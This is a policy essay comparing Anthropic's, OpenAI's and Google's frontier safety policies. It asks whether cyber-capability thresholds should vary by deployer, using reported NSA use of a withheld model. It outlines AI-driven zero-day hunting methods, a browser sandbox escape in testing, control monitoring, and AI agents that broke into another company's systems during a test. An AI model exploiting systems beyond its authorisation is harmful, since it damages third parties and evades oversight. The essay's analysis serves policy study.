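# Should dangerous-capability thresholds depend on who is deploying the model?

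## A model withheld from the public and used by an intelligence agency

The companies that train the most capable AI models publish rules on what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. These rules usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. One example is the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from an ability, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or running classifiers, which are programs that flag dangerous exchanges. Companies also vet and monitor users, and they guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without the company's permission.

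A dangerous-capability threshold describes the model, not who is using it. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides who gets access. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use, which may be the developer, another company or a state agency. A rule is deployer-relative if it depends on who the deployer is, and not only on what the model can do. Tiered access is an example, in which the developer gives different groups different versions of a model, or the same version under different restrictions.

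Whether limits on dangerous abilities should depend on who deploys a model became a practical question in 2026. The American developer Anthropic built a model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public because it was too good at breaking into computers. Within weeks, reporters learned that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying for the United States, had the model. By June, they were reporting that the agency was using it for offensive cyber operations.

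An offensive cyber operation means entering, disrupting or spying on another party's computer systems without its consent. People hired by a company to attack its own network may use the same techniques, but this isn't an offensive operation because the company has consented. Offensive operations often rely on a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps an attacker uses to take advantage of a flaw, for example to gain control of the machine.

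### The April restriction

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026. According to the model's safety document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff first spent 24 hours checking that it would not damage internal systems, a step the company had never taken before. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available.

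Access went instead to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the access programme, named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentioned "over 40 additional organizations" without naming them. Press reports usually put the total at about 40, a little below Anthropic's own figures.

Anthropic said it withheld the model because the skills that let it find flaws for repair also let it find flaws for attack, and broad availability would speed up attackers. It also expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report that Anthropic's security researchers published with the launch, compares the model with fuzzers,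 tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to find ones that make it crash. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but they also became a standard tool for defenders. The researchers expected language models to go the same way in the long run, but worried that attackers could gain more during the transition if developers released models carelessly.

So the case for withholding Mythos rested on breadth and timing. Anthropic did not argue that nobody should have the ability.

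According to the system card, the partners received the model "for defensive cybersecurity purposes only", with looser safeguards than a public release would have had. Classifiers sorted risky use into prohibited (such as building a computer worm), high-risk but sometimes legitimate (such as developing an exploit), and mostly legitimate (such as looking for vulnerabilities). The classifiers only monitored the partners' use, but in a general release Anthropic planned to block prohibited use outright and high-risk use in many or most cases.

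Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release, but it made that judgement outside its written thresholds. It stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules linking a model's abilities to safeguards. The common description of Mythos as a model that crossed a danger threshold is therefore imprecise.

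### How good the model was at breaking into things

Most of the numbers come from Anthropic. The clearest comparison uses flaws in Firefox 147 that Anthropic found with Mozilla, the browser's maker, and that Mozilla fixed in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned those flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and another 29 times it got only as far as controlling the processor's registers.

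The test was easier than attacking a real browser. According to the system card, the model attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox, which normally keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Nearly all the successful runs also used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

A second test covered roughly a thousand open-source projects, with about 7,000 points at which the model could try to make a program fail. Anthropic graded each crash on a five-step scale, from a simple crash to complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten separate targets, all of them fully patched.

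Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a description. Opus 4.6 had scored 0.67. Mythos Preview also solved every challenge Anthropic ran from Cybench, a set of hacking-contest puzzles, but this mostly shows that Cybench had become too easy.

The zero-days were what alarmed people. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and, in a short prompt, essentially asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had ranked as most promising, and a final copy filtered out trivial reports. The team used this procedure to find exploitable zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

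One of these flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can report which stretches of data have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of a reported stretch but not its start. This would have been harmless, except that the position numbers wrap around, like a car's odometer. An attacker who put the start about two billion places from the true position could cause an arithmetic overflow, after which the system treated a single number as both too low and too high. It then deleted its only record of missing data, tried to attach a new record to the deleted one, and crashed. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. This flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. On FreeBSD, a related system, the model wrote an exploit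 that gave a stranger on the network full control.

Users needed less skill than one might expect. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a way to run code on someone else's machine and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

Outsiders could not check most of the flaws, because over 99% were still unpatched in April and Anthropic could not publish their details. The company hired professional reviewers, who looked at 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Outside testers also ran an early version of the model against simulated networks. On a mock corporate network, it completed an attack that would take an expert more than ten hours and that no other frontier model had completed. But Anthropic limited its conclusion to small networks with weak security.

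In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also questioned how special the model was, in a letter asking the US government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos models. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* quoted them as calling the models "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories had a reason to play down the danger, since they wanted the restrictions lifted, but many said they regularly used competing models for this kind of work. If they were right, the marginal risk of Mythos (the risk it adds to what other available models already make possible) was smaller by June than the April numbers suggest.

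### What is known about the NSA

In its April announcement, Anthropic acknowledged "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, but it did not name any agency as a user.

Later that month, Axios' *Scoop* cited two anonymous sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One said the agency was among the organisations Anthropic had not named. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model, but noted that other users mostly scanned their own systems for flaws. Anthropic declined to comment and the NSA did not respond. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had by then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over other military uses.

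A second article, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of April 21, reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks, had no access to Mythos, though Anthropic had briefed it on the model. This is slightly awkward for a programme meant to put defenders first. The lack of access may have had more to do with the state of CISA, which the administration had spent a year shrinking, than with Anthropic's priorities, but Axios did not establish the reason.

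On June 2 Anthropic expanded the programme. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Most other outlets reported 150 as the new total.

A few days later, the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping staff use the model for offensive operations and adapt it to specialised tasks, according to a summary in Tom's Hardware, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The sources thought the model would be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were helping with any active operation. The report relied on two people familiar with the arrangement, according to Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys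 Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA publicly confirmed it.

Other outlets retold the story with varying confidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* described the agency's offensive use as already under way. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, wrote more cautiously that the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and had now begun to explore offensive uses. Curry's account fits better with what the Financial Times's sources said they did not know.

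The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, also described leaked terms of a contract, then close to completion, that would bar the model from processing Americans' data. That clause does not settle what the agency may do to foreign networks.

The defensive side of the NSA's work is better documented, though the first public account of it was garbled. The Associated Press reported that Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, told a Senate hearing on June 11 that the model had needed only hours to get into nearly all of the government's classified systems, a claim he attributed to the NSA's director. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reported an unnamed US official's later explanation that the flaws had turned up in a red-team test. A red team attacks its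 own organisation's systems with permission, so this was not an offensive operation in the sense defined above. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) relayed an official's view that Warner had misunderstood the director, and added that the red teams' authority to use Mythos reportedly came through Project Glasswing.

The fullest account of the offensive side since June is a New York Times story from August, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Officials, again unnamed, said the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing American military defences and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials described tests of whether the model could get into highly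 protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said that shutting this work down would have been "unilateral disarmament".

Together, the reports make it very likely that the NSA had the model, and fairly likely that it was preparing and testing the model for offensive use. Two newspapers with good sources reported the offensive work two months apart. Their accounts agree, although they may have talked to some of the same people. Neither report shows that the NSA has used Mythos to break into a foreign network.

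### One model under two names

In April, Anthropic said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. In June it released a version of the model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, alongside the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Both temporarily went offline that month after a government directive on foreign users.

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different protections. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) described Fable 5 as making the model broadly available while blocking "dual-use cyber work", meaning work that could serve attack or defence. The post also announced a more limited form of access to Mythos 5, in which customers could have it scan code they owned and return a list of flaws and suggested patches, but could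 not talk to the model directly or ask it for an exploit. By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted security professionals at several levels of access.

The arrangement was still in place in November, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

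This changes the comparison between the public and the NSA. In April, a few dozen organisations had access to Mythos Preview and the public had none. Since June, the public and vetted organisations have been able to use the same trained model, with only the safeguards and terms of use differing. Which version the NSA has is not publicly known. Defense One reported in June that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 but might keep earlier versions under older arrangements.

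### What exactly would depend on the deployer

The question of whether thresholds should depend on the deployer combines several issues that can be separated. A rule about a dangerous capability has a trigger that determines when it applies, requires certain safeguards once it applies, and permits some uses but not others.

If the threshold depended on who was deploying the model, Mythos's skill with zero-days would count as dangerous when the general public had the model and as unremarkable when the NSA had it, so giving it to the agency would trigger no special precautions.

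If the safeguards varied by deployer but the threshold did not, Mythos would count as dangerous everywhere. The public would get it with blocking classifiers, while the NSA would get it without them but under vetting, monitoring and tight security for the weights.

If a model's permitted uses depended on who deployed it, the NSA could use Mythos to break into a foreign government's network, while a bank with the same model and safeguards could attack only its own.

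Much of the argument over Mythos confuses the safeguards a user needs with what that user should be permitted to do. Anthropic has openly varied the safeguards since the first day, when it let its partners' requests through and planned to block the same requests from everyone else. A critic can accept that and still object to the permission given to the NSA. Conversely, believing that a state may spy on its rivals does not establish that it needs weaker safeguards, because an agency entitled to break into a foreign network could still have the model's weights stolen.

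Varying the trigger is the most radical of these changes and the hardest to defend, at least for an ability like this one. If the rule never applies to a favoured deployer, nobody has to ask what safeguards that deployer needs. Under the other two changes, the developer has at least recognised the danger and has to explain how it is managing that danger.

### What would count as an inconsistency

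Almost at once, Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), a short commentary on the newspaper's report, called Anthropic's restriction of Mythos "at odds with its quiet cooperation with Fort Meade", the NSA's headquarters. Treating two parties differently is not in itself inconsistent, though the two decisions do look odd side by side. A pharmacist is consistent in selling morphine to customers who have a prescription and refusing those who don't.

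Treating two cases differently is inconsistent unless they differ in a way that bears on the reason for the rule. A pharmacist can consistently give morphine only to customers with a prescription, because the rule exists to keep morphine for people who medically need it. Customers also have different surnames, but those have nothing to do with medical need.

Whether the two decisions are consistent depends on which of Anthropic's reasons one considers. Its main worry was broad availability, and giving one agency access doesn't make the model broadly available, so by that reason they are consistent. The model's usefulness to people without security training gives weaker support for the same conclusion. The model gives an untrained person an ability they never had, whereas the NSA already employs experts, but an expert organisation can probably do more damage with the same tool.

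Offensive use is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for restricting the model, which was to give defenders a head start in finding and fixing flaws before attackers could use them. An agency that plans to break in through a zero-day needs the flaw to stay unpatched, which leaves every other user of that software exposed in the meantime. There is no conflict if the NSA reports every flaw it finds, but keeping some for itself would work against Anthropic's purpose.

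Anthropic described Mythos Preview as available to partners for defensive purposes only. If the NSA's offensive teams got the model on those terms, as its red teams reportedly did, offensive use would break the rule, regardless of whether thresholds should depend on the deployer. If they got it under a separate agreement, Anthropic gave one deployer a permission that it denied to the rest, and it has not said publicly what relevant difference justified that. The Decoder guessed that Anthropic sees no conflict with its values because its demands on the Pentagon had always concerned the protection of Americans. That might reconcile the NSA work with the company's stand on surveillance, but it does not explain why an ability too dangerous for general release is acceptable when the targets are foreign.

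Passing the test would not make the arrangement right, either. Anthropic could remove any inconsistency by taking Mythos away from the NSA or by giving the unrestricted model to everyone, and hardly anybody thinks those would be equally good. A company can also apply a bad distinction consistently. Anyone who thinks that being a state agency justifies a different trigger, different safeguards or a wider permission has to argue for each separately.

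## What the developers' safety policies say about who may use a capability

A developer that gives a state agency a capability it denies the public might be following a rule it published in advance. Such a rule would belong in its frontier safety policy, the general term for documents like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish one, and all three allow weaker safeguards when the users are few or trusted. None of the companies settles in its policy whether a government may use a dangerous capability against another government's computers.

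### A policy with no threshold for hacking

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the oldest of the three. Version 3.4, the ninth since September 2023, took effect on July 8, 2026. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic means harms on the scale of an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems.

It centres on a table of four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these two if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known kind of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. Another covers sabotage by the model itself where people rely on it heavily and give it wide access. The last covers models that could do, or dramatically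 speed up, the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI.

None of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy is for hacking. One could try to count writing exploits as weapons development, which falls under the research threshold, but for now Anthropic tests for that threshold only by looking at AI research. A model could find zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system without crossing any of the four thresholds.

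Anthropic was probably not following a written rule when it withheld Mythos Preview in April. It says it did not withhold the model under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the policy's changelog shows no cyber threshold being removed between April and July. On April 2, five days before the announcement, Anthropic (2026) amended the policy to make clear that it could pause development or take similar steps whenever it saw fit, even where the policy did not require it. The company presented the change as a clarification for readers who had found the previous version unclear. It may have had nothing to do with Mythos, but it is consistent with the decision to withhold the model.

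Because Anthropic restricted Mythos at its own discretion, it can loosen the restriction for a particular customer without breaking any promise in the policy, and outsiders have little to check the decision against. With a threshold written in advance, they would have known which ability made Mythos dangerous and what safeguards would make it acceptable. Anthropic would presumably answer that AI moves too fast for detailed rules, which is the reason it gives for not listing specific tests and safeguards in the policy's current version.

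Anthropic's policy was stricter until February 2026, promising to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic then rewrote it, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The table now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The toughest language about states is in the industry column.

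### Where the user enters Anthropic's rules

Anthropic defines both weapons thresholds by who would gain the ability. The lower threshold concerns people such as students, who could do much more if a model explained how to make a nerve agent. The same explanation would add little for a chemist in a state weapons programme, who may already know the process.

Anthropic's threshold depends on how much the model could help a hypothetical student, which is easy to confuse with a threshold that depends on the deployer. If the model could help the student a lot, it has crossed the threshold for every deployer. Mythos Preview would probably have crossed a similar threshold for cyber capabilities, since engineers without security training used it to get a working exploit overnight. Anthropic would then have been supplying the NSA with a model past the threshold, and would have had to explain which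 safeguards the agency needed.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current threshold for new chemical and biological weapons refers instead to a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top universities, though a state programme could still meet that description.

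Unlike the thresholds, the safeguards explicitly depend on the user. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers that guard against dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users. In October 2024, the company began to distinguish general access from internal use, safety testing and access for sufficiently trusted users. It required a general release to withstand intensive red-teaming, and required a combination of access controls and monitoring for the other cases.

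In non-binding plans published at the same time, Anthropic said it would judge partners on their overall trustworthiness and whether their use of the model was beneficial. This vetting would make up for the safeguard that Anthropic had relaxed. An intelligence agency might be judged trustworthy, but people could still dispute whether its use was beneficial, because breaking into a foreign ministry would help the agency's government and harm the ministry.

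The strictest demand applies at the automated-research threshold, where Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its model won't greatly raise the chance of any user causing a catastrophe, even a user who has the support of a top-tier state. The argument must cover both use of the developer's products and theft of the weights. Anthropic makes no exception for friendly states, so on a plain reading the demand covers the NSA as well as its Chinese counterpart.

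It is less clear how much this industry recommendation would rule out. Anthropic has not bound itself to follow it. It also applies only once a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or once AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to speed it up further. The harm must also be catastrophic, so stealing documents from a foreign ministry would not qualify, though disabling a large country's power grid might. An agency could therefore do a great deal of spying with such a model before the developer's argument failed.

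Anthropic's security recommendations draw a different distinction, between actors inside and outside a shared safety regime. For models past the research threshold, Anthropic suggests protecting the weights at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The developer would plan for the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Actors inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. The reasoning seems to be that a thief who must follow the same enforced rules is less likely to use the stolen model recklessly.

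Under this clause, an actor gets lighter treatment because somebody enforces rules on it, and good intentions or the right nationality would not be enough. Anthropic does not extend this principle to government users, though one could do so by giving an agency under strict outside supervision a model with fewer restrictions than an agency without it. The clause covers whom to guard the weights against and does not settle who may use the model for what. Anthropic also does not claim that a credible regime exists yet. It describes third-party oversight, possibly through national regulation, as the best way to create one.

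Anthropic mentions government as a deployer only once in the table, in the row on sabotage. It expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. It adds that the same danger may later arise in systems "deployed within government", so here a government deployer is a reason for more caution.

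### Would an agency-only model appear in a Risk Report?

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out what its models can do, what safeguards it has in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports must cover all "publicly deployed" models, as well as internally deployed models that pose risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those in earlier reports.

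A model that Anthropic supplied only to the NSA would not clearly fit either description, because the public would not have it and its main users would not be Anthropic's staff. The policy does not define "publicly deployed" in a way that settles which description applies.

Under the policy's narrower wording, Anthropic could probably leave an agency-only model out of the reports without breaking its promise. The broader reading has some support, because when Anthropic introduced the reports in February, it described them as quantifying risk across "all our deployed models", without the word "publicly". Anthropic can also include any model voluntarily.

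The gap is smaller for Mythos than this suggests, because Fable, the public version, is the same underlying model. A report on Fable therefore has to cover the same abilities. But the agency's version may have different safeguards, which a report on Fable need not describe.

Including the agency's version might not tell the public much either. Anthropic may redact details to comply with national security restrictions or contracts, but it must disclose that it has done so. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Anthropic has to show it to an outside reviewer only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the redactions are heavy, or if the trust that oversees the company asks for a review.

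The reports could still be useful here because Anthropic requires itself to explain in them why the benefits "to the world" justify the risks. That standard is hard for an espionage tool to meet, since one state's gain is often another's loss. Someone who thinks American intelligence makes the world safer could argue that the NSA's use meets it, but Anthropic would have to make that argument in writing.

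The policy also requires the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, to review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with the policy. A contract to supply the NSA would almost certainly count. However, the officer only has to check for consistency with the policy, which has neither a cyber threshold nor a rule on espionage. The officer might therefore catch a clause that gave the customer unrestricted help with biological weapons, but could approve one that allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic does not promise to publish the outcome of the review.

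### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. It tracks biological and chemical abilities, cyber abilities and the ability of AI to improve itself, where these could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

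A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically.

The Critical level is much higher. A model reaches this level if, with tools but no human help, it can find zero-days and build working exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". (Hardened systems have added defences against attack.) A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

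At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders, and safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model widely within the company. At the Critical level, it needs safeguards while it is still developing the model, whatever its plans for deployment. It must "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough.

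OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the closest these policies come to a cyber threshold that ignores the deployer, because it applies before anyone deploys the model. OpenAI treats a Critical model as dangerous even inside its own data centres, where an employee could misuse it or the model could act on its own. The rule applies however reputable a customer is, though the customer's reputation can affect which safeguards OpenAI then requires.

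OpenAI accepts several kinds of argument that a malicious user will not cause severe harm. The company can show that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, or that monitors would catch abuse in time. Reputation matters because the company can also argue that the people with access will not use the model in a way that risks severe harm, which it calls "trust-based access". Possible measures include identity checks, special usage rules for trusted actors and different conditions for different users. OpenAI's examples of such conditions even include giving some actors the weights.

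An intelligence agency looks like a natural candidate for this treatment. OpenAI could plausibly argue that ordinary espionage is unlikely to cause severe harm. It would struggle to argue the same about an attack on a power grid, even a lawful one, because it defines severe harm by deaths and damage and makes no exception for enemies. OpenAI also includes the hacking of military systems by "unilateral actors" among the catastrophes it associates with the Critical level, and foreign military networks are an obvious target for an agency like the NSA.

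OpenAI's framework mentions the US government as a source of advice about risks and as an authority to consult about nuclear dangers, but does not discuss it as a customer.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for safeguards at the High level "super vague", because OpenAI had not made clear how much assurance would be enough. That criticism is stronger when a safeguard relies on trusting the user than when it relies on refusals, because OpenAI can measure how often a model refuses a set of dangerous requests, but it is hard to think of a comparable test of what a state will do with a model.

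### Astra, the first Critical model

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule on the night of August 6, 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this conclusion the next day. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing.

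OpenAI had already slowed down after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it intended to deploy. When the post was published on August 18, many Astra workloads and OpenAI's largest planned training run were still on hold. The large run restarted on August 28. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

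OpenAI announced on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The strongest evidence that it met the threshold came from tests in which experts gave the model a goal, source code and standard research tools, and could supervise it for safety but not offer ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model needed 29 hours to break out of a browser and run code on the underlying computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

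Whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems is debatable. The outside security company Irregular had Astra attempt 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI seems to have resolved the doubt cautiously.

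Two days later OpenAI released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) described as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that reaches Critical, the highest level, needs stronger safeguards, and the company can release it once its leaders judge those safeguards sufficient. While Anthropic withheld a model without relying on any written threshold, OpenAI released one that had crossed its highest threshold less than four weeks after the first warning.

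OpenAI held back the advanced cyber work. It opened this first to a small group of testers and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defenders. According to the system card, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker could use a flaw, under ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming tasks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

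In a separate test of advanced cyber requests beyond the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5%, even under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI describes that purpose as authorised defensive work, so an agency that wanted to use Astra for offensive operations would need some other arrangement.

One phrase in the system card leaves slight doubt about what trusted users may attack. OpenAI's list of harmful things Astra might do on its own initiative includes acting against somebody else's live system "without explicit trusted-user authorization". Read literally, this makes the trusted user's permission decisive, but an operation is offensive because the target's owner has not consented. The passage concerns a model acting without instructions, so OpenAI probably did not mean to settle what trusted users may attack, though the phrase would still be a poor basis for a rule.

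OpenAI mostly followed its own framework. It strengthened the safeguards during development, as the Critical level requires, and delayed parts of the work at considerable cost. Whether it halted development is debatable, since some Astra training and testing continued under the new controls. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the Critical level and was specifying adequate controls as it worked.

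The timing of the revision is harder to defend. In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, and on August 18 it was still promising to do so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was in progress because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI then classified Astra under the 2025 definition and released it. It had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, but that document explains how OpenAI's practices fit Californian and European law, and OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

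As a result, OpenAI explained what it considers adequate at the Critical level after it had built the model, in blog posts and a system card. Those explanations covered a public launch and a programme for defenders. A state agency that asked for Astra with fewer restrictions would negotiate without a published standard for its case.

### Google's allowance for small, private releases

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies to the models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google published the first version in May 2024 and version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. The framework's main thresholds are called critical capability levels. A model reaches the cyber level if its help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

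Google's definition is looser than OpenAI's. It does not mention zero-days or hardened targets, and a model could qualify by helping human attackers without being able to attack anything alone.

Before releasing such a model to outsiders, Google has to write a safety case, an argument that others can assess for why the severe risks are now acceptably low. It does not have to write one for internal use of a model whose danger is misuse by hackers. Google has extended safety cases to large internal deployments, but only for models that could greatly speed up AI research (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Its deployment safeguards for cyber abilities therefore depend on a release outside the company, whereas OpenAI's Critical rule applies from development onward.

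When Google weighs the remaining risk, it considers the scope of the deployment, on the grounds that small and private deployments may pose "substantially less risk" than large or public ones. It also considers how well the safeguards work, how often people have tried to misuse similar models and what other public models can already do.

A footnote even allows Google to skip its assessment of whether a model has reached a critical level if the release is low-risk, for example to a few trusted testers. Elsewhere, Google defines low-risk external deployments as small, private releases restricted to particular outside groups or organisations. A release to a single intelligence agency would fit the wording of that definition.

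This is the closest any of the three companies comes to a trigger that depends on who deploys the model, though it falls short of one. Google's reviewers must still find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached the critical level, and they need a safety case if it has. A favoured deployer can avoid only the measurement of the model's capability. The reviewers are supposed to allow for the worst result, but they may have to do so without knowing how capable the model is.

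Having fewer customers lowers the chance that one of them will turn out to be a criminal, so deployment size is a sensible guide to that risk. It is a poor guide when the customer is an agency that intends to break into other people's systems. Google's reviewers could account for this, because their list also includes the likelihood and consequences of misuse. But Google describes misuse as harm caused by "threat actors" and does not say whether a government customer could be one.

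Google notes that well-resourced state actors might want to steal a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it recommends a level of security aimed at insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. It argues that automated defences would help the world adapt to a theft, and that stronger protection would hold back innovation too much. Google's actual security may be better than this minimum. If it isn't, choosing carefully which government agencies may have the model would do little to stop other agencies from stealing it.

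### Verdicts on the three policies

A company would contradict itself if it declared an ability too dangerous for any deployer and then exempted one without giving a reason. None of the three companies has done this in writing.

Anthropic's policy doesn't address state use of cyber abilities. Anthropic's decisions to withhold Mythos from the public and supply it to the NSA are both compatible with the policy, but only because no rule in it applies to either. Anthropic deserves little credit for such weak consistency. The closest thing to a conflict is the recommendation about users backed by top-tier states, which would be relevant to the NSA if a model crossed the automated-research threshold.

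OpenAI's policy sets consistent requirements for different deployers. A model that reaches the Critical threshold is classed as Critical regardless of who deploys it, and any user who gets weaker safeguards must still be unlikely to cause severe harm. OpenAI has not said how it would apply that test to a state. The doubts about Astra concern whether OpenAI kept its own procedural promises, not whether it favoured one deployer over another.

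Google's policy is also consistent, since the size of a release can affect its risk. It is the most permissive of the three towards a single government customer and, like the others, does not cover what that customer may do.

| Policy | Trigger | Safeguards | Permission | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Same for every deployer, but no cyber threshold | Trusted users can get exemptions from classifiers | No rule on state cyber operations | Silent on state use; compatible with both Mythos decisions |
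| OpenAI, version 2 | High and Critical cyber levels, the same for every deployer | Vary with trust; at Critical, also required during development | No rule on state cyber operations, but trusted users must not pose a risk of severe harm | Consistent between deployers; silent on state use |
| Google, version 3.1 | One cyber level, though Google may skip the assessment for small, private releases | Vary with the size of the release and other factors | No rule on state cyber operations | Consistent but permissive; silent on state use |

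## The view that one limit should bind every deployer

The three policies leave a gap on state use, and the simplest way to fill it would be a limit that binds everyone, with no lighter version for governments or trusted banks. People who want this worry that a limit does little if it changes whenever an important customer asks, and they needn't think the NSA is reckless to hold that view.

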